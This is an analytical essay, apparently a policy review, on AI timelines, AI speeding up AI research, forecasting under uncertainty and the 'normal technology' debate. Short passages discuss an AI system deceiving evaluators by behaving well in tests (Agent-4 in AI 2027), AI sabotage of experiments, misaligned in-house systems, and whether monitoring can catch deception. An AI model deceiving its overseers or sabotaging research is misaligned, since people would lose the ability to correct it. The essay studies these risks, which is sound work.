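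An episode from August shows how a company's public statement can be accurate but could easily give readers the wrong impression. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a factor above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

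Outsiders can be fairly confident that Anthropic's benchmark scores are rising faster than they used to. The factor of two is less certain, and outsiders have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

### Why 1.7 times the progress takes far more than 1.7 times the work

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combine METR's two guesses into one number. They estimate that if progress has doubled and AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, AI alone makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast. (Raising 2 to the power 0.8 gives roughly the same answer, 1.74.) Speeding up overall progress this much is a much larger effect than giving every employee a tool that makes them 1.7 times as productive.

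Ajeya Cotra explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic study and did not see the unredacted version. In her first step, as in *AI 2027*, AI speeds up only algorithmic progress, while training compute keeps growing at its usual rate. To double overall progress, algorithms therefore have to improve more than twice as fast as usual. Cotra estimates that they would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

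Better algorithms in turn take both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, using a standard formula from economics called Cobb-Douglas:

speed of algorithmic progress = (research work)^½ × (computing power for experiments)^½

If computing power stays fixed, tripling the speed of algorithmic progress takes nine times as much research work. The table applies these two steps to both overall figures.

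| | Overall progress 1.7 times as fast | Overall progress 2 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic speed-up needed, if algorithms normally supply half of progress | 2.4 | 3 |
| Algorithmic speed-up needed, if they normally supply two thirds | 2.05 | 2.5 |
| Speed-up of research work needed | 4.2 to 5.8 | 6.3 to 9 |

Making researchers 1.7 times as productive would speed up algorithmic progress by only 30%, and overall progress by 15% to 20%.

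Cotra's third step is that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. Normally, companies make up for this by hiring and adding computing power. To stay at double speed without a matching increase in computing power, a company needs its research work to grow faster than hiring allows, and AI has to supply the difference. Cotra thinks that after several months of this, AI may have to speed up researchers about tenfold.

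Cotra compares this to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. That is a bigger gain than having ten times as many people, who would get in each other's way. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this kind of gain "serial labor acceleration" and tests for it by asking whether the company would be just as happy if its staff lost all AI assistance but got several hours for every hour that passes.

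Anthropic's employees put their own speed-up at about 12 on average, close to Cotra's figure. METR treats this as very loose evidence because it comes from informal emoji polls on the chat service Slack. People may be thinking of the tasks where AI helps most, such as writing code, and forgetting the hours when it doesn't help. The match is encouraging for Cotra's argument, but both numbers are too rough to confirm each other.

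Cotra's estimate is also sensitive to the assumption that work and experiments matter equally. If algorithmic progress is 2.5 times as fast as before, the equal split implies a 6.3-fold speed-up of research work, before the adjustment for harder ideas. The speed-up would be 3.7-fold if work counted for 70% and experiments for 30%, and 21-fold if the shares were reversed.

### From faster research to superintelligence within a year

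Cotra then asks what happens if the acceleration compounds. If researchers now do a year's work in about a month and use that time to build better AI, that AI should speed them up further, so the next improvement arrives sooner and provides an even larger speed-up. She concludes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

A made-up example shows how a twofold acceleration can lead to an explosion. Suppose progress runs at twice the old pace today, and the pace doubles again whenever AI has advanced by what used to be a year's worth of progress. The next year's worth takes six months, the one after that three months, and the one after that six weeks. However many are added, the total never exceeds twelve months. If the pace rises by only 40% each time, the total approaches 21 months. If the pace doesn't rise at all, each year's worth keeps taking six months and there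 is no explosion.

METR's estimate is a rough measure of how fast progress is now, but the extrapolation depends on how the pace will change. That depends on how much better AI researchers get and how much harder the problems become, the two opposing effects Lifland described with *M* and *β*. One year of data, most of it from a single company, is limited evidence for predicting the change.

The extrapolation also holds only if AI is the main cause of the acceleration and keeps helping once experiments, rather than coding, hold research back. The Cobb-Douglas formula is optimistic here because it implies that enough extra labor can always make up for a shortage of computing power. If it can't, progress will level off however fast researchers become. Finally, the extrapolation would fail if a company or government decided to stop the process.

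None of these objections shows that Cotra is wrong. Lifland and colleagues report that a simple model by Tom Davidson, whose estimate of a three-year takeoff appeared earlier, also gives about a year to superintelligence, but only if better software alone can keep progress accelerating. The redacted evidence on bottlenecks might have helped outsiders judge, above all, whether it can.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

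The AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*, has revised its forecasts several times. The revisions are easy to misread because they refer to different milestones. Full automation of coding comes first. A superhuman AI researcher comes later, when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI", the group's term for AI that is better than the best human experts at virtually every task, comes later still.

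| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Automated coding and the takeoff that follows | 2027 is the most likely year, but the median dates are somewhat later |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | About three to five years later than in April |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Earlier than in December |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 |
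| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the forecasters expect it in 2027 |
| November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

The group's views have changed a lot in less than a year, and by more than the dates suggest. Anyone who expected automated coding around 2030 had to expect a superhuman researcher even later, and the group now expects one in 2027.

The forecasters moved their dates in December 2025 mainly because they had improved their model, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains. In April 2026 they moved them because AI agents had improved at coding faster than they expected. Kokotajlo had thought that AI would need to handle tasks that take a human three years, with 80% reliability, before coding was fully automated. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough to lower that requirement to one year.

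METR's study prompted the November change. Lifland and colleagues calculated that a 1.7-fold acceleration was five months ahead of the original *AI 2027* scenario. Their model, last run in August, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, which were the most aggressive in the group. They then tried several other ways of estimating when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

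| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the extra speed-up that each index point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only the cases that match a 1.7-fold acceleration now | February 2027 |

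The five results are close together but not independent. They draw on overlapping data from one company, some of it self-reported, and several build directly on METR's estimate. If AI's share of the acceleration is much smaller than METR thinks, many of these dates will move together.

The February date deserves particular caution because the model behind it failed an important test by giving the present situation less than a 4% chance. Selecting the few cases that fit does not fix whatever was wrong with the model, and the group could not reach strong conclusions about what that was. When the group also required the model to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the forecast moved later.

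When a forecast and a measurement disagree this much, either could be wrong. METR itself would not be surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3. That would be much closer to what some researchers had expected, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5. The group had good reason to bring its forecast dates forward, but its new agreement on 2027 makes the question look more settled than the evidence allows.

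### Why progress is getting harder to measure

Better tests would help to settle the matter, but good tests are becoming difficult to build. METR is best known for its "time horizon", the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs for it. Cotra described the problem in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026). In January she had predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do almost everything in the test, and few very long tasks remained to distinguish strong models. For many of those, METR had to guess how long a human would take, since timing experts on week-long projects is slow and expensive.

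METR published a new set of tests on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR added much longer tasks, and more open-ended ones that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

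The first result matters for the forecasts because designing a good evaluation is part of AI research. It takes the kind of research taste that brings the largest gains in *AI 2027*, and developers can't easily train models for it because no program can check whether an experiment was worth running. But METR tested public models here, while its study of Anthropic included stronger ones that the public can't use. We also can't tell from a score of zero how soon it might rise. In METR's earlier tests, models went from failing most of the long tasks to completing nearly all of them.

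Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, checks the time horizons implied by benchmarks against figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

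This objection doesn't refute METR's estimate for Anthropic, because AI can make researchers much faster by doing hundreds of short tasks while they decide what to do next. It counts more against expecting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, because a company without human researchers would need AI to make those decisions too.

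## RAND's advice on acting when the date is unknown

Better measurements may narrow the range of forecasts, but a government can't count on having them before it must decide. RAND, a nonprofit American policy research organization, addresses this problem in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). The paper reviews methods for forecasting AGI, which it defines as AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as humans. It concludes that planners should spend less effort on predicting when AGI will arrive and more on working out how to prepare for several possible dates. Defense planners already prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is.

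### Why the forecasts cannot settle the date

Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because nobody has had the kind of feedback that weather forecasters get every day. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from forecasts that had already failed. AI researchers know the technology but have no special skill at forecasting. "Superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions about world events, have that skill but lack the researchers' knowledge of the technology. There is no evidence on which group deserves more weight.

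Forecasts of AI progress over the next year or two do have a track record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. These results make it harder to dismiss short timelines as company hype. But a test over 18 months of fast progress favors the most optimistic forecasters, and someone who is right about next year's coding tools may still be wrong about superintelligence.

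Forecasters are also unsure which model to use. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, partly because he now thought the length of task AI can complete was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what length of task would correspond to automated coding, or whether any finite length would. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but a law that takes three years to pass can't follow an estimate that moves by more than a year in one quarter. Decision theorists use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where informed people cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that should produce them.

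Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when an ability first exists inside a company, when it is widely used, and when it has measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right. In 2024 war games, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

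The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted "AGI 2027" in October 2026 without defining AGI, according to Lee (2026) in the Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 Forecast Be Scored?"). An expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times what a human costs. The panel's median forecast, published in June 2026, was 2050. A definition makes it possible to score a forecast, but it doesn't make forecasters agree. According to Sarma and colleagues, people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timelines.

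They also object that the companies investing most in AI publish some of the shortest timelines, and their spending then looks like independent evidence for those timelines. A company may spend heavily only because it fears falling behind. Forecasters and AI companies also share social networks, so forecasts that agree may share a mistake. RAND's own review is not entirely independent of these companies, because models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of its text. The researchers who directed and checked the drafts saw no sign that the models' errors favored one conclusion.

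Forecasts can also influence what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about how fast computer chips were improving, and became a timetable that chipmakers felt they had to keep. Forecasts of short AI timelines may attract money and talent that bring AGI closer, or alarm governments into slowing it down. If governments did slow it down, a warning that was right when it was made would later look like a false alarm.

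Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, gives a harsher version of this objection. On this account, companies and investors make promises too grand and distant for anyone to check, which keeps money and political attention flowing for years and weakens democratic oversight. This would explain how a false forecast could last, but it doesn't show that any particular forecast is false. The objection applies much more to an undefined "AGI 2027" than to a forecast that names a milestone and a year, which anyone can check once the year is over.

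### What 2,778 AI researchers expected in 2023

When Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026, the most recent large survey of AI researchers was more than two years old. Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran it in October 2023 and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They contacted people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them (15%) replied.

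Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. They told both groups to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. The table shows the years by which the combined forecasts reached a 10% and a 50% chance, along with results from two earlier surveys.

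| Survey | Every task, 10% | Every task, 50% | Every occupation, 10% | Every occupation, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The 2023 50% dates for automating all tasks and all occupations are 69 years apart, even though occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why. People who got the question about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made full automation seem harder. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have thought about adoption despite the instructions. Sarma and colleagues, who warn about definitions in their review, make the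 same mistake when they write that full automation of labor requires economic deployment.

The format of the question also affected the answers. Grace and colleagues gave half of the respondents years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half probabilities and asked for years. On the question about tasks, the 50% date was 34 years away (2057) for the first group and 17 years away (2040) for the second.

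The answers about extinction have similar problems. Each respondent saw one of three versions.

| Possible cause of human extinction, or of similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so extinction from losing control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. The median answer for losing control was nevertheless twice as high. The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high figures. People who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%, but they may have thought about it because they were already worried. A minister can't work out from these answers whether the risk is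 5% or 10%, but they do show that the worry is common among AI researchers. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of them put the risk at 10% or more, although 68% of those asked about the overall impact thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

More than half of the researchers called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but the researchers generally did not think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. That is reasonable if they expect human-level AI in 2047, but only if solving alignment takes much less than 24 years.

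Survey respondents' views on takeoff hardly changed while their timelines shortened. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become explosive within two years of machines outperforming humans at every task. The expected date of that milestone moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

In October 2023, the respondents thought it would be 19 years before AI could research and write a high-quality paper on machine learning. Three years later, by METR's estimate, AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, though it could not yet do the most important parts on its own. The AI experts whom Todd scored had also expected slower progress than occurred. They were a different group, and their forecasts covered only 18 months, but their mistake is a reason to suspect that 2047 is too late.

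Some late forecasts are recent, however. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel reached its median of 2050 in spring 2026. Opinions about what to do may have moved further. In 2023, 35% of respondents said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The questions differ, so the true shift may be smaller than it looks.

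### Is it worse to prepare too late than too early?

If nobody can settle the date, the government can compare the two possible mistakes. If powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and the government has not prepared, companies might release dangerous systems without safeguards while officials improvise rules. If the government prepares and powerful AI doesn't arrive until 2050, it has hired experts and built testing laboratories earlier than necessary, but these are useful anyway. By this argument, the government should prepare for the early date even if the late one is more likely.

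In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar case. They think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century, but they argue that even someone who is unsure should prepare, because much of the preparation would waste little if it turned out to be unnecessary. For example, a company can promise to add specific safeguards if a test finds a particular dangerous ability, and until then it pays for little more than the tests. Waiting for certainty leads to what they call the evidence dilemma, in which conclusive evidence would arrive too late to be useful. They compare waiting to trying to buy home insurance after seeing smoke under the kitchen door.

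RAND also points out that some opportunities disappear before the danger arrives. The United States and China could agree today that whichever of them first builds superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of getting everything, but once one country has won the race, it no longer has a reason to sign.

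Sarma and colleagues accept part of the asymmetry argument but warn against relying on it too much. Early rules can burden small companies more than large ones, obstruct developers who publish their models openly, and restrict AI tools that defend against attacks. They can also discourage research, and the discoveries lost as a result can't be counted. Spending on a speculative danger leaves less money for present ones. Taken to the extreme, the asymmetry argument can justify almost any expense, because its supporters can always point to a possible catastrophe.

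The comparison with insurance suits some measures better than others. A homeowner knows the premium, knows roughly how often houses burn down, and can rely on the insurer to pay. Hiring people to test AI systems is fairly similar, since its cost is known and modest. Halting an industry is different because it could cost a great deal and still fail to prevent the disaster. To defend a measure like that, its supporters also need to estimate how likely the disaster is and how much the measure would reduce the risk. Economists need the same numbers to estimate how much to spend.

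### Robust actions and bets on a date

Sarma and colleagues try to avoid the choice by looking for robust actions, meaning measures worth taking under most of the futures considered plausible. They recommend that governments build technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track progress, and forums for international coordination. These would be useful whether AGI arrived in 2030 or 2050, and even if it came through a method nobody uses today.

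Other measures depend on when powerful AI will arrive. Strict near-term safety requirements make most sense if it is close, while a wait-and-see policy on jobs relies on it being further off. Officials who adopt such measures should state which date they are assuming and decide how they will review it.

The evidence officials need also depends on the policy. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists, even if the company never sells it, so security officials need access to models before release. Here Sarma and colleagues side with the asymmetry argument and advise officials to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts, because stopping and starting is expensive. Employment policy can respond to falling wages or job losses once they appear, but better unemployment insurance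 and retraining take years to set up, so governments have to do that in advance.

This advice is sensible if AGI arrives between 2030 and 2050 but less helpful if it arrives in 2027, because expertise and international forums take years to build. Sarma and colleagues concede that under the shortest timelines many of their preparations would not be ready, and they advise starting now with whatever can be done quickly. Their list of robust actions also leaves the hardest decisions open. Whether to require companies to get a license, or to stop them from training more powerful systems, depends on how close the danger is.

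### Planning for the date with a 10% chance

Some people who worry about AI risk argue that when being late could be irreversible, governments should have safeguards ready by the date at which there is a 10% chance that AI has arrived, rather than by the median forecast. If safeguards are ready only at the median date, AI will already have arrived in half of the cases. Engineers reason similarly when they build a sea wall to withstand a rare storm instead of an average one.

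Applied to the 2023 survey, this rule moves the deadline from 2047 to 2027 for tasks, and from 2116 to 2037 for occupations. The two 10% dates are only ten years apart, compared with 69 years for the 50% dates, so a planner who uses the 10% dates has much less need to understand why the two questions produced different answers.

The rule has weaknesses. The 10% threshold is arbitrary, and a planner who used 5% or 20% would get a different deadline. Grace and colleagues obtained their dates by averaging respondents' probability curves, so a minority who expected AI very soon could account for most of the 10%. A deadline can also lead a planner to abandon measures that are worth taking. A five-year safeguard project begun in 2023 would have missed a 2027 deadline, but on the same forecast it would still have had a good chance of finishing before the AI arrived.

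### How lead time changes what is urgent

A safeguard's lead time, which distinguished the two dams in the first section, is a better guide than any single date. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a safeguard takes *L* years to build and works only if it is ready before AI arrives. Each year, if AI has not yet arrived, it has a probability *h* of arriving.

If work starts now, the safeguard will be ready after *L* years. If work starts next year, it will be ready after *L* + 1 years. The delay makes no difference if AI arrives within the first *L* years, because the safeguard would be too late either way. It also makes no difference if AI arrives after year *L* + 1, because the safeguard would be ready either way. Starting now helps only if AI arrives in the single year between these two periods. For that to happen, AI has to stay away for *L* years and then arrive in the next one:

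chance that starting now helps = *h*(1 − *h*)^*L*

| Time needed to build the safeguard | *h* = 5% a year | *h* = 20% a year | *h* = 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.8% | 16% | 25% |
| 3 years | 4.3% | 10.2% | 6.3% |
| 10 years | 3.0% | 2.1% | 0.05% |

For the three-year safeguard, urgency rises and then falls as the annual chance of AI arriving, *h*, increases. At 5% a year, AI is unlikely to arrive in the one year that matters. At 50% a year, it has a seven-in-eight chance of arriving before the safeguard is ready. Urgency is greatest when *h* equals 1/(*L* + 1), or 25% a year for this safeguard. A very short timeline therefore makes quick measures more urgent and slow ones less so.

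Takeoff speed also changes the result. If takeoff is slow enough that a safeguard finished up to two years after AI arrives is still useful, a three-year project is equivalent to a one-year project. If AI has a 50% chance of arriving each year, the chance that starting now helps then rises from 6.3% to 25%.

These percentages give only the chance that a year's delay matters. A planner still has to multiply them by the harm the safeguard would prevent, and compare the result with the downsides of starting early, including the chance that next year's evidence would have led to a better design. Real safeguards may also provide some benefit before they are complete, and the annual probability will not stay constant.

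The example still helps explain why people with different timelines recommend different policies. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecasts, which put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, is close to the right-hand column. That person should favor measures that take months, such as giving outside testers more access or, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, changing the rules that keep officials in sensitive posts from using the best AI models. Someone who accepts the expert panel's median of 2050 has an *h* of about 3% a year. At that rate, a year's delay matters in 2.8% of cases for a one-year project and 2.1% for a ten-year project, so a treaty or a new training program for experts is nearly as urgent as a quick fix.

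If a government gives both views equal weight and averages the results, a year's delay matters in about 14% of cases for the one-year project and 1% for the ten-year project. If the two would prevent equal harm, the quick project should come first, but a slow project that would prevent much more harm could still deserve an early start.

### Triggers, and who would notice them

A government that can't decide how close the danger is could agree on a trigger, an observable event that sets off a stated response. Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers: AI that completes several-week software projects on its own, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Either should make officials revise any plan that assumes a long timeline. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a similar threshold, automation of half of machine learning researchers' work, to mark the start of an intelligence explosion.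 They worry that if progress comes in modest steps, no single step will convince people that something serious is happening.

Later in their review, Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses. AI has already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests meant to stay difficult for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any of these milestones. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, people dispute what they mean once AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. These two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger only starts a review. But officials can ignore the result of a review. The lack of response to earlier milestones could equally be a reason to make triggers binding, since nobody had committed to act when AI reached those milestones.

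Somebody also has to notice that the event has happened. Even after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR could give only a rough estimate of the acceleration there. Determining whether AI does half of AI research would take similar access and an agreed way of counting. Sarma and colleagues want companies to develop standard measurements, but they expect individual companies to hesitate because the figures could help competitors or invite regulation.

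The trigger must also come early enough for officials to respond. A response that took three years to prepare would come too late in a takeoff as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, so triggers can only set off measures that officials have already drafted, staffed and given a legal basis. Officials may have little time left for that work, since Sarma and colleagues cite projections in which AI handles week-long projects as early as late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent acceleration continues.

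## "AI as Normal Technology" and the reliability of risk estimates

The case for preparing early assumes that advanced AI would change the world soon after it arrived, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the change would be slow. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic new policies. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They present this slow transformation as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

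Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024, before publishing "AI as Normal Technology", that nobody can estimate the chance of human extinction from AI well enough to guide policy. That argument is independent of the paper's view that AI will spread slowly. Someone who expects AI to spread quickly could still distrust every estimate of extinction risk.

### Why AI might spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages: the invention of new methods, such as large language models; the development of products that use them; and adoption, when people and firms change how they work. A sudden advance in methods does not make the later stages sudden. Electric generators had little effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station. Factory owners gained much from electricity only after they rearranged their buildings around production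 lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Generative AI looked similar in August 2024, when 40% of American adults used it but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

Products take longest to develop where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through repetition, by driving, collecting data and driving again, but their development took more than two decades because developers could make each round of testing on public roads only slightly more ambitious than the last.

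Safety concerns then slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis shows the danger of more complex models. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected what doctors already knew.

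This is good evidence about hospitals and offices, but it is weaker evidence against *AI 2027*, which plays out largely inside one company. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that risks come much more from deploying AI than from developing it. But a company that lets its own model write its code and run its experiments has deployed it, even if no one outside can buy it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they concede that attackers can use AI to do harm without waiting for organizations to adopt it. They are referring only to human attackers, but a misaligned system inside an AI company wouldn't have to wait for other organizations to adopt it either.

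### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the idea of superintelligence, arguing that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and more knowledge. In their view, AI is another such tool, so AI systems should be compared with people who use AI. In chess, the human partner adds almost nothing, but they attribute this to speed and expect few important tasks to be like it. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

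"AI as Normal Technology" describes a two-step path to disaster in which AI becomes more capable and gains power, and then people lose control of it. Researchers who fear a takeover doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to give AI good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would prevent the first step by withholding power from AI, using ordinary engineering methods such as giving a system access only to what its task requires, making its actions reversible, and installing automatic cut-offs.

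Companies in a race may hand over the power anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that unsafe products fail, and give self-driving cars as an example. Waymo was cautious and leads the market, while Cruise was more aggressive and lost its license. They admit that this didn't hold for social media, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm back to a product. Sabotage by an AI researcher would be more like the social media case, since a sabotaged experiment is hard to tell from one that failed by chance. Their analysis also leaves out military AI, where a race might be most dangerous.

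On misalignment, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might steal them, and that its owners would then withdraw it long before trusting it with anything important. Early testing of this kind works against a system that takes orders too literally, but a deceptive system would behave well in the tests, as Agent-4 mostly does in *AI 2027*. They call deception "a mere engineering problem" because developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AI systems to catch it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that control without alignment is enough. The central question is whether detection methods will keep up with the systems they are meant to catch, which researchers can at least partly test on today's models.

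### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to aim for resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and limit the damage. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which restricts who can have powerful AI, for example through licenses, export controls or a ban on models that anyone can download.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues against restriction partly on practical grounds. Many organizations know how to build capable models, and training is getting cheaper, so a government would need increasingly harsh measures to keep the restrictions working. Restriction would also leave society relying on a few models, and a flaw in one would affect everything built on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A persuasive email, for example, could be marketing or fraud, so the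 paper favors placing defenses later, in spam filters and browser warnings. For biological weapons, it favors screening orders for synthetic DNA.

"AI as Normal Technology" sorts its proposals by whether they would still help if AI turned out not to be a normal technology. Early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and technical expertise in government would help in either case. Promoting competition and freely available models would counter the concentration of power, but would make a superintelligence harder to contain. The paper recommends pursuing these two policies "cautiously" for now and being ready to change course. It thus admits that resilience is not always a robust action in RAND's sense.

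In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions gain only a few months, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones. A few months matter little if AI changes the world over decades, but in a one-year takeoff they could be a large share of the time available to understand what is happening. The value of restriction therefore depends on takeoff speed, which the two sides disagree about. The time needed to build resilience is also a problem. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that the American federal government is bad at all this.

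### What changed in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, the day the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts forward, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), written with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani. They still expect human and organizational change to set the pace, and still call resilience the most neglected defense.

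The main change is that they take AI that automates AI research more seriously. The 2025 essay covered the subject briefly and predicted that automation would increase gradually. The new one announces a research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, whose first agenda item is measuring progress towards self-improvement. In an early test, AI agents wrote research papers about AI, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected them. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks where a computer can check the answer and open-ended ones. METR found something similar when it asked models to design evaluations.

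Narayanan and Kapoor have also become more critical of people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They agree that clinical trials would still take years if AI found new drugs quickly, but write that the next step is to ask how trials could become faster. This is sensible, though it makes their own forecast less secure. If governments and firms can remove bottlenecks, and AI gives them a strong reason to, the decades it took to electrify factories are a weaker guide to how long AI will take to spread.

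### Do experiments limit what intelligence can do?

Some bottlenecks may be physical, in which case no reform will remove them. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, makes this argument with a formula and a simulation. Luuk, who works at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, distinguishes three things. Intelligence (*I*) is skill at choosing which hypotheses to test. Knowledge (*K*) is what an agent can already look up, and control (*C*) is what it is able and permitted to do. With each scored from 0 to 1, the agent's effect on the world is

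*IKC* + *KC* + *C*

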